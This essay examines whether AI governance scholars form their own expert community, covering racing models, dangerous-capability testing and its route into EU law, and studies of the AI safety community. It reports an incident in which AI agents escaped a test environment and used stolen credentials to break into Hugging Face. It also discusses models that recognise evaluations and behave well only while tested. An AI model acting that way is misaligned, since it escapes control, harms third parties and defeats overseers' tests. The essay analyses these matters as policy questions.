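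Recent models differ on whether greater danger slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hurt everyone drops out of the comparison each side uses to decide when to move, so even a very large danger doesn't slow the race. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on Armstrong and colleagues and on the economics of patent races, reviews results in which a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. It also reports that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the 2013 result on information, since ignorance may make a race safer even though rivals who have agreed to slow down need to see what the other is doing.

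### Policies that follow from the theory

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between nations, sharing technology, and steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. Only the last is mainly a technical job. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same model and studies one policy, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. A company that benefits from a rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it, which corresponds to less enmity in the 2013 model. In the example with two teams that know each other's skill, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

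An alignment researcher would be unlikely to reach this proposal by studying neural networks, so the policy enterprise seems to draw on separate knowledge. Whether governance scholars share one enterprise is less clear. Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, describes a community that "has come into its own" and lists its proposals, among them licences for developers, controls on the inputs to AI, temporary or permanent pauses, and new international agreements. But Maas also found that the field lacked clarity about its research programmes and had more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting solutions. Licences and a permanent pause are hardly parts of one plan, since a scholar may support licences because she hopes they will make a permanent pause unnecessary.

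### A gap that insiders noticed

In 2019 a contributor to an online forum where many alignment researchers write asked who was working on global coordination over AI. The contributor later saw a small sample of governance researchers' unpublished documents and noticed that they differed from the technical discussion. In the documents, the governance researchers assumed that a developer could make AI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety, so the main task of coordination was to stop developers from spending too little. Technical researchers, meanwhile, were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount would be enough, in which case the world would eventually have to stop, limit or slow AI development. In terms of the racing model, governance researchers were asking how to keep s close to 1, while the pessimists doubted that any amount of spending could bring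 s close to 1.

Two respondents agreed with this description, though one said it fitted only governance people who weren't very involved in alignment. Another proposed convincing researchers at OpenAI and a few other organisations that safe and competitive AI was impossible, then asking them to tell the governance researchers. The original contributor doubted this would work, because most alignment researchers didn't think it was their job to produce evidence that their problem was too hard, and governance researchers would probably dismiss the few who tried as outliers. Somebody else had a strongly different impression but thought the two of them couldn't settle it without discussing particular people.

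The most useful reply came from someone whose views fell about midway between those of the contributor and the typical governance researcher. This person put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, the chance of such an AI that also resisted correction at about 6%, and the chance of extreme international cooperation at about 5%. The respondent traced the disagreement to whether the AI of the next 25 years would be impossible to align, how plausible extreme cooperation was, and how much it mattered for researchers to build credibility. Only the first question is technical. A governance researcher could have agreed with the pessimists about alignment and still thought a worldwide halt too unlikely to be worth working on.

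Still, a handful of people discussing private documents is thin evidence. The gap may also have arisen because news reached governance researchers late, in which case they were badly informed and had no rival view. Surveys such as LEAP, which repeatedly asks several groups of experts for forecasts, are a better place to look for a lasting difference.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) attributes errors in legal definitions of AI to the absence of computer scientists when lawyers, civil servants and policy analysts drafted them. For example, the drafters confused the text a model produces with the ordinary code that acts on that text. This supports the claim that policy people and technical people have different training, but one group's ignorance of the other's field is not evidence of a second expert community.

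### Borrowed premises

Governance scholars may also take their most important beliefs from technical alignment researchers. Ben Pace argued in a comment on CarolineJ's *Global online debate on the governance of AI* (2018) that a person's model of the alignment problem determines about 90% of the variance in strategy. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field, gives the example that if most of the extreme risk comes from misaligned AI agents, governance should concentrate on influencing whoever will build them first. Scholars who accept a different account of the risk should do something else. Even the racing model begins with a borrowed premise, since Armstrong and colleagues assume that skipping precautions makes a disaster more likely and cite earlier writers on why advanced AI could be dangerous.

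One reply is that most expert communities borrow premises from other fields and can still know things those fields don't. The arms control experts whom Haas's colleagues studied took the effects of nuclear weapons from physicists and added a theory of how governments would behave once they had the weapons.

The reply is more convincing about how to pursue a goal than about which goal to choose. If alignment is feasible but expensive, the racing model's remedies are sensible, but if it isn't feasible, merging teams and sharing profits still leads to disaster. Governance scholars therefore can't choose a goal without trusting somebody's judgement about alignment. Once they have one, though, it is their job to work out which companies or governments would go along with it. For that reason, Pace's 90%, which was not a measured figure, seems too high.

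### Two problems that keep meeting

In practice, the problems of alignment and competition are hard to separate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race between the United States and China would reduce the time and resources available for alignment and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy would also make public debate about the risks harder. An alignment researcher therefore needs some view about geopolitics to know how much time she has.

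*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), offers the clearest evidence that a boundary still exists between governance and technical research. It treats structural risk as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and defines it as harm that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper leaves structural risk out of its plan because addressing it often requires "new norms or institutions", which an AI developer can't easily supply. The technical work would still help regulators, since methods for aligning a model with any chosen target would let them hold models to standards that are hard to state precisely. But Dafoe is one of the co-authors, so the paper may show only that he brought his concept to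 the company when he joined.

Other technical researchers move freely between alignment and governance. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats preventing gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of society's work, as a goal that can motivate technical research. A researcher might train models to flatter users less, partly to keep people from becoming isolated in their own beliefs. Technical AI governance has also become more organised. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), written for the field's second workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, uses a taxonomy of six capacities that governance needs, including access to models, verification and security. People who build verification tools don't fit easily into either community.

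### A subject is not yet a community

Governance scholars could have their own subject and still lack the shared beliefs that make a community. Commenters on Dafoe's essay had trouble even defining the subject. One guessed that AI governance meant "all the non-technical stuff" that people need to sort out about AI risk, and another called this basically a favourite definition. The first still doubted that any positive definition would cover the same work, because people preparing for a secret national project to build superintelligence seemed to belong in a different category from people trying to protect equality as ordinary AI spreads. The second replied that the field was young and would specialise once researchers knew which problems mattered most.

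Some recent defences of a separate governance paradigm make the difficulty worse. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) presents safety as a matter of institutional design and democratic accountability as well as correct code, and asks whose intentions a system carries out. Dafoe could accept all of that, but a scholar who starts from democratic accountability may have little use for the racing model. Someone who starts from the racing model may welcome a merger of companies that the first scholar would regard as a dangerous concentration of power. Interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggest a similar division. Governance researchers complained that there is little evidence on AI's effects on people, while those in alignment and technical AI governance were more interested in catastrophic harms that may not have happened yet.

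Others deny the division. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for instance, treats the AI safety community as a single epistemic community. Dafoe, the founder of the field, hoped for a "metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, and feared an "isolated island". Governance scholars could still form their own community if such a community can have many outside contacts, but Dafoe wasn't trying to build a separate one.

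A bigger problem for the case is that many technical people believe the racing theory too. Slides for Dafoe's talk *Governing the AI Revolution* quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who warned in January 2017 about a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Shah and colleagues want common standards for the same reason. In 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI and, having experienced competitive pressure there, complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

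People can believe a theory without being able to work with it. Many doctors believe that poverty makes people ill, but they leave the study of wages to economists. Governance scholars can likewise claim to know more than Hassabis about when a race becomes dangerous and which agreements would hold. That claim is most plausible for those who study competition between developers of the most advanced models, and much less plausible for the staff of GovAI or CSET as a whole. Even the scholars who study this competition owe their central model partly to people who worked on technical safety. The year before they published it, Armstrong and Bostrom co-wrote a paper on how to control an AI that only answers questions.

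## The case that governance scholars are brokers between researchers and governments

Governance scholars who take their premises about dangerous AI from technical researchers may still be useful, because they can pass on what the researchers know to people who would otherwise never hear it. Many British regulators lack technical AI expertise, as well as resources and powers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Technical researchers, in turn, seldom know which agency could require a test or how a company's lawyers would read the requirement.

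Publishing more research doesn't by itself make it useful to governments. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year, while basic facts such as what people use AI models for remained unclear. He also doubts that plain-language summaries help officials much, because a language model can write one on demand. In his view, they can't replace a brief that applies the evidence to a particular policy, which only someone who knows that policy can write.

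The deception test shows what such a brief could add. Suppose that 10% of models are deceptive, and that the test misses 30% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 70 deceptive and 18 honest ones, and passes 30 deceptive and 882 honest ones. A flagged model is therefore deceptive about 80% of the time, and a model that passes about 3% of the time. A scholar who understands these figures might suggest inspecting any model that fails the test, but not allowing a release on the basis of a pass alone. Neither the researcher who has the error rates nor the official who has the power to make rules is likely to think of this rule alone.

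### Communities, worldviews and problems

People who call governance scholars a bridge can mean different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They write about the tension between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that has mostly studied injustice and harms that AI already causes, but their distinction also applies to bridges between researchers and governments.

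Bridging communities means creating links between people, for example by holding a workshop for alignment researchers and officials. Bridging worldviews means connecting the values and norms behind each side's position. An alignment researcher may think a company should have to show that a powerful model is safe, while an official may think the government has to justify every burden on a company. A governance scholar can explain each view to the other side, but she can hardly reconcile them without taking a position of her own, so bridging worldviews fits the role of a mere broker least well.

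Bridging problems means finding a question that both sides need to answer. One example is how often a deception test misses a deceptive model, since the researcher wants to improve the test and the official wants to know how far to trust a pass. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this kind of bridging and expect shared problems to eventually bring the communities closer. When they compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, they found that safety and ethics researchers shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. However, they counted work from GovAI, RAND and the Oxford Martin initiative as AI safety research, so their comparison cannot show how far governance scholars are from alignment researchers.

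They also describe a failure, compartmentalised coexistence, that is easy to mistake for bridging. Two groups attend the same meetings and divide the work neatly, but never ask how the parts affect each other. Alignment researchers could build the deception test while governance scholars drafted the law requiring it, and nobody might notice that the law gave companies a reason to train their models to pass it.

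### How a test became a European rule

Tests for dangerous capabilities have moved from AI laboratories into law, so they are a good example of what brokers do. In 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to do so. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to escape from the developer's control and run copies of itself elsewhere. They wrote that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if misused or misaligned.

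Technical researchers had already begun such testing. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, had tested whether the models could spread by themselves. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The paper added a plan for using the results, which would help a company decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it. Governments would make outside audits compulsory, and under a mature system a company might need approval from an auditor or regulator for a risky training run.

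Governance scholars helped write this plan, but they weren't go-betweens for people who didn't know each other. Of the 21 authors, 13 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, which Dafoe had left for Google DeepMind and Leung for OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, was also an author.

The plan left out the governance scholars' most distinctive idea, structural risk. Shevlane and colleagues excluded it because it depends so heavily on factors outside the model that testing the model reveals less about it. A test that finds a model can write a cyberattack cannot show whether competition will make the company release the model anyway.

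Companies then wrote the idea into their own policies. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The idea reached these policies mostly through company staff and METR, which had argued for policies of this kind. Each framework added detail by naming levels of capability at which the company promised stronger safeguards. But the companies dropped the outsider's power to say no. They chose the levels, judged the results and could rewrite the documents. The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the British government intended to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, which would have restored some of the outsider's power.

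Governments meanwhile began to hire testers who didn't work for the AI companies. Britain founded the first institute for this, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and Leung later joined it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* presents such institutes as a source of technical expertise inside government that concentrates on evaluation rather than enforcement. An institute that only evaluates cannot stop the release of a model that fails. About a year after opening, the British institute tested an Anthropic model jointly with its American counterpart, according to MLex's *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. Granados Hernández's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says the British institute is now respected in both Washington and Brussels.

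The reasons officials gave for testing also changed. Shevlane and colleagues had justified it by the danger of mass death. Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US institute, gave a commercial reason in an interview quoted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*: "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption". Her argument can also persuade people who expect no catastrophe, but it gives a government less reason to pay for tests of unlikely disasters, since customers may trust a product without them.

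Policy researchers then worked on turning the tests into common standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which draws on work from CSET, argues that standards could make regulation workable and evaluations comparable. The European Union needed something like this because its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Bommasani points out that researchers haven't agreed on what the state of the art is.

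The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a partial answer. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Of the 2023 authors, Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. The code turned the proposal into specific commitments. Signatories have to write a safety framework, assess their models for four kinds of risk (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation), report to the Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. The code does not require a regulator's approval before release, and structural risk isn't among the four.

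Signing is voluntary, but evaluation is mandatory, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The duty to evaluate has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026, so as of late 2026 it has been in force for only a few months.

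This history only partly supports the broker view. Governance scholars helped connect a testing method to audits, reports and legal duties, which the people who built the tests might not have done alone. But the idea spread largely because the same few people changed jobs or joined drafting groups. Haas proposed identifying expert communities by looking for names that recur in this way, so the recurring names fit his theory as well as they fit brokerage. The case is also a success, so it doesn't show how many technical ideas governance scholars tried and failed to pass on.

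### What translation changes

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025), an article in *Internet Policy Review*, examines two attempts to connect research and policy, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. It focuses on sociotechnical research, which studies the social, cultural and economic conditions that shape AI systems. People often urge sociotechnical researchers to "translate" their findings for policymakers, but the article concludes that brokering between researchers and governments takes more than simpler communication. Success also depends on relationships, and academics, officials and practitioners do not meet on equal terms.

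Their second case is partly an insider's assessment. Three of the four authors work at the research institute Data & Society, whose policy team collaborates with the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, according to Data & Society's *Policy Engagement*. Staff who build relationships with officials may be inclined to think that relationships matter most. Still, the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. It reports that contact between academics and British officials has grown since the Covid pandemic, with a stronger network of chief scientific advisers and better-funded university teams, but warns that more activity doesn't necessarily mean a more effective exchange of knowledge.

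A translator also decides what to leave out. In the history of the capability tests, structural risk disappeared at the first step and the fear of catastrophe faded at a later one, although nobody had to misreport a finding. Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, argue that technical assessments alone cannot govern AI, because harm also depends on which institution uses a system and who designed and operates it. A governance scholar who tells officials only about alignment researchers' results would therefore give them an accurate but incomplete account.

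The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of findings. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, describe a workshop on people's long-term relationships with AI systems. The participants were five senior university researchers, four practitioners from regulatory bodies and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. They disagreed about little. The organisers suggested this was because the workshop dealt with general challenges rather than specific predictions, and because most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory instead of building AI tools. An official told only that the experts agreed would not know that the choice of participants may have contributed to the agreement.

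Defenders of the broker view can accept nearly all of this. If relationships matter, people who have them are more valuable, and an official is better off with a scholar whose selection he knows about than with one who claims not to select. But defenders have to give up the idea that brokers are interchangeable. Two honest scholars with different contacts may give the same official different accounts of the same risk, so it makes sense for him to listen to both.

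### Researchers who speak for themselves

Officials could also ask technical researchers directly. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can make international discussions less political, partly because they are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than political leaders are. Bommasani, then at Stanford, wants to give researchers a permanent way to do this. He distinguishes between producing evidence, bringing it together, and forming a scientific consensus. He argues that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with 96 experts, does the second task well, but that nobody does the third for AI policy.

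He thinks NeurIPS should follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because the conference is prestigious and drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. The IPCC's scientists reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, and use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood where they remain unsure. Governments edit its summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. NeurIPS could start with a year-round working group, a special category for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates. It could also measure agreement with surveys before and after the conference.

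Bommasani anticipates that many researchers will say that policy isn't the conference's business, or that the field is too divided. Some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. Citing CSET's Toner, he replies that people who disagree this deeply can still agree on how to measure things. His working group would include researchers who specialise in AI policy, so the proposal would bring some of the brokers into the conference without making them unnecessary.

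It also leaves governance scholars a good deal to do. Bommasani restricts it to questions that depend on scientific expertise, such as which evaluations are reliable and what they cost to run. He says that how much a law should cost companies goes beyond science. A survey of machine-learning researchers also wouldn't show whether companies would keep using their better tests once the law required a standard one.

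Bommasani acknowledges critics who say the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. This matters for AI because experts disagree most about extreme risks. If officials listened only to a consensus, the worries that led to the dangerous-capability tests might be the first to be left out.

Technical researchers who work for AI companies face a more practical obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By the beginning of October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation;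 and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

The two sides explain the dismissals differently. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations.

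Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also fear that the company may use their dismissal to limit outside auditors.

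Since OpenAI has given no details, outsiders can't tell whether Korbak shared something he shouldn't have. Only his account connects a dismissal directly to METR, and METR is an evaluator, not a government, so the case is modest evidence about the risks of direct contact. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its staff can lose their jobs over how they share information with outsiders, and they may not know beforehand what the company allows. A scholar at GovAI or CSET can tell an official that a company's tests are weak without risking dismissal by that company. She may have learned this from someone inside, whom she can shield from some of the risk, but she will have less to pass on if people like Korbak become more cautious.

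### Brokers with goals of their own

A broker who wants a particular law has a reason to pass on the findings that support it. Shevlane and colleagues explained a method of testing and, in the same paper, asked governments to make outside audits compulsory, so officials who learned about the tests from that paper also learned what the researchers wanted them to do.

Some institutions avoid this by summarizing scientific evidence for policymakers without recommending policy. United Nations University (2025) describes such bodies, and the IPCC follows the same rule. Governance scholars could adopt it too, which would make them more neutral but less useful, because an official who has to choose between three bills usually wants to know which one to choose.

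A broker that calls itself neutral may still have policy goals. Partnership on AI's *Public Policy* describes the organisation as a non-profit, "not a trade group or advocacy organization", but also says that it helps to shape AI policy. Data & Society is more open about its aims, which makes it easier for officials to take them into account. Its policy team sets out to challenge industry-dominated accounts of innovation. Global Center on AI Governance's *How do we foster inclusive and collaborative AI policy research* notes that working more closely with governments makes some researchers worry about their neutrality, but recommends it because research done without officials often leads to no policy.

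Shevlane and colleagues published findings that hurt their own proposal, which suggests they were acting as brokers. A lobbyist for compulsory audits would have had little reason to do this. They warned that a model might recognise a test and behave well, and that companies might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. They also warned that a test can miss an ability nobody has thought to look for. For example, users of GPT-3 took many months to discover that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Sharing results could also show a company that it was falling behind and tempt it to cut safety work to catch up. However, most of them worked for companies that would have had to submit to the audits and had no reason to hide the tests' weaknesses, so their openness is weaker evidence that they were brokers.

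The official can check the scholar who supports the deception-test bill in the same way, by asking her how often the test misses a deceptive model. If she answers "three times in ten" and then explains why she still wants the law, he can rely on her as a broker even though she is also an advocate.

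## Two cases against the division: one AI safety community, or several policy communities

An official who treats a governance scholar as an expert in her own right, or as a reliable go-between, assumes that governance scholars form a single, distinct group. Some people think they belong to a larger AI safety community that includes alignment researchers. Others think they form several communities, because people who study AI policy want different things and disagree about how to get them.

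### A community that recruits its own members

The fullest case for a single community is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They studied people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices) and threats to humanity's survival. They argued that these overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

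The research began in 2022. Ahmed had been meeting members of the community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and saw them as a tight cluster on the edge of academic life. When the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up a philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, she wanted to see how its money would affect their ideas, she told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The group therefore started from the fund and asked who did AI safety work. They then examined the community's epistemic culture, meaning a field's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe, at four sites: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

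Many people join through career advice and web forums. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online discussions about doing good and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads forum posts on how to make the models safer. Ahmed and colleagues say real people follow much the same path. The forum posts don't go through peer review. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that members feel such urgency that they build on one another's work very quickly.

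Forecasting produces dates and probabilities, which make it easier for people who fear that dangerous AI will arrive soon to argue for a grant or a law. Outsiders use these numbers too. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went around the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI causing doom.

Research papers put the community's concerns into a form that other specialists can cite and test. Prize competitions let a funder pay for answers to a question it chooses, and can attract entrants with no contacts in the community. Each of the four activities can support the others. For example, a student may change careers because of a forecast of early danger, pay for her first paper with prize money, and have that paper cited in the next forecast.

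Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these practices reinforce one another and sustain the community. They also found that its members are spread across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which they think ensures that the community will keep shaping debate about AI. This finding matters most to the official because, if it is right, the researcher who built the deception test and the scholar who supports the bill may have read the same books and posts before one went to a laboratory and the other to a policy institute.

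The community also survived FTX's bankruptcy in 2022, after which the Future Fund closed. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the research would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever. The community doesn't depend on a single donor, although common funders bring its members closer together. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds, reported in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for transformative AI.

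### Governance as a department of AI safety

A contributor to a forum for effective altruists drew a similar picture, dividing the AI safety community into four overlapping groups: strategy, governance, technical work and movement building. On interpretability, for example, strategy people ask how best to spend money, governance people ask which policy suits a particular setting, and technical people try to make models easier to interpret. Movement builders find out what the other groups need and recruit for them. The contributor named Dafoe and Garfinkel as typical of governance, and Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah as typical of technical work.

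The same contributor compared the community to the US government. Strategy was the executive branch, governance was the State Department, technical work was the federal cybersecurity agency, and movement building was the government's recruitment service. In this analogy, a governance scholar resembles a diplomat, who may know far more about foreign governments than the president does but works towards the president's goals.

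Commenters questioned this part. One asked whether governance people should defer to strategy people. The contributor thought "deferring" was too strong but suspected that many governance workers would like guidance on strategy. Another commenter saw no reason to separate the two, because governance researchers already thought about overall strategy as well as particular rules. The answer matters because a community, by Haas's definition, has its own policy enterprise, and a group that only carries out someone else's strategy has expertise but no separate enterprise.

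The forum account covers only people working to prevent an AI catastrophe, so it cannot show that governance scholars in general belong to the AI safety community. It doesn't include the CSET analysts who examined Chinese defence contracts, for example. The contributor, who initially had support from an FTX grant, also claimed no expertise and asked for corrections.

### Where the community ends

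In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus about what makes a research topic part of AI safety, although the field increasingly includes proposals for governing AI. They recommended counting any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on bias, privacy and economic harm, which many safety researchers treat as marginal.

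The rule would also bring in most governance scholars, but people who want AI to do less harm may have nothing else in common, so a community this broad is unlikely to share causal beliefs. CSET's narrower definition of AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as "an area of machine learning research", leaves out most of what CSET does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a compromise in which AI safety covers technical controls, organisational processes and governance standards, with alignment as its technical core.

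Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects who reads whose work and whom politicians invite as experts. If AI safety means only catastrophic risk, an official who asks for "the AI safety view" of a bill will probably not hear from anyone who studies discrimination.

The law professor Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks a precise definition is impossible because people belong through shared concerns, not formal membership. He also argues that the community is not insular, since it has members in many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI and stand to lose from regulation. But he counts people who have never called themselves members as long as they raise similar doubts, and almost any community would look diverse if an observer counted its sympathisers.

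Transformer reaches the opposite conclusion. Its article describes researchers who train outside universities, publish on their own forums, and often live with, work with and date one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided ordinary machine-learning venues, and one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. There are sensible reasons to stay within the group. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a new research team, said that an applicant he knew was much easier to assess than a stranger from the internet. But a group will hear fewer objections if it hires people it knows and publishes where they read.

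A pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers similar evidence. Of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny, and only one researcher coded it. A more important limitation here is that the pilot and nearly all of Transformer's examples concern technical researchers. Governance scholars have to persuade officials who don't read the forums, so they may hear more objections.

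### Shared forums and shared beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas also required shared causal beliefs and a policy enterprise. Under Ahmed and colleagues' looser definition, two people who fear the same catastrophe and trust the same forecasts belong to the same community, even if one thinks compulsory testing would prevent the catastrophe and the other thinks it would only reassure the public.

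People can read the same forum and still disagree about causes. In 2019, for example, a forum discussion of governance researchers' unpublished documents was about a disagreement over whether spending more on safety would be enough. Ahmed's observations support this distinction between taking part in a community and agreeing with its ideas. She told Hendrix that she used to meet people in effective altruism clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. Some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get a semester free of teaching and regarded it as an ordinary grant.

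The study's starting point also limits what it can show about governance scholars. Researchers who begin with an effective altruist's philanthropy will find people connected to effective altruism. They can show that these people form a community, but not what share of governance scholars belong to it. Ahmed told Overthink that the people this work attracted had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and some philosophy. She did not list law or international relations, which many governance scholars bring to the subject. The four sites also do not include legislative hearings, policy briefs or closed workshops with officials, where governance scholars do much of their work.

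A better test would start with the research staff of GovAI, CSET, CAST and the Oxford initiative, find out how each person entered the field, and ask what they think causes AI risk and what would reduce it. If most of them came through the forums and career programmes and gave the same answers as alignment researchers, the single-community view would be right about them. Ahmed said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism, so the test might undercount people who came by that route.

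Ahmed is a critic of the community she describes. She has worked at the AI Now Institute, and her study appeared in a special issue on ideology and power in AI. The issue's editors said that earlier reviewers had found some of its papers too quick to generalise about people. The editors rejected this criticism, saying the papers rested on evidence. The forum contributor, an insider, described much the same structure as Ahmed, so her distance from the community is not a good reason to dismiss her study.

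Later writers have sometimes claimed more than she and her co-authors showed. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, for instance, credits this epistemic culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. The earlier study described how the community keeps itself going. Counting its members in policy organisations would not show how many laws they changed.

### Three disputes in 2026

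People who think governance scholars form several communities can point to public debates. On 11 September 2026, Hendrix moderated a panel on what AI governance demands right now at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). The speakers were Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now; Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations; Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer with posts at Johns Hopkins and the Center for a New American Security. The panel included both Plueckebaum, who also runs a laboratory for technical AI governance and would fit easily into the AI safety community, and Kak, whose institute once employed Ahmed, that community's critic.

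The most heated current dispute is over chip export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips. The American controls mainly target China. In November 2026 a scandal surrounded the chip company Nvidia and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

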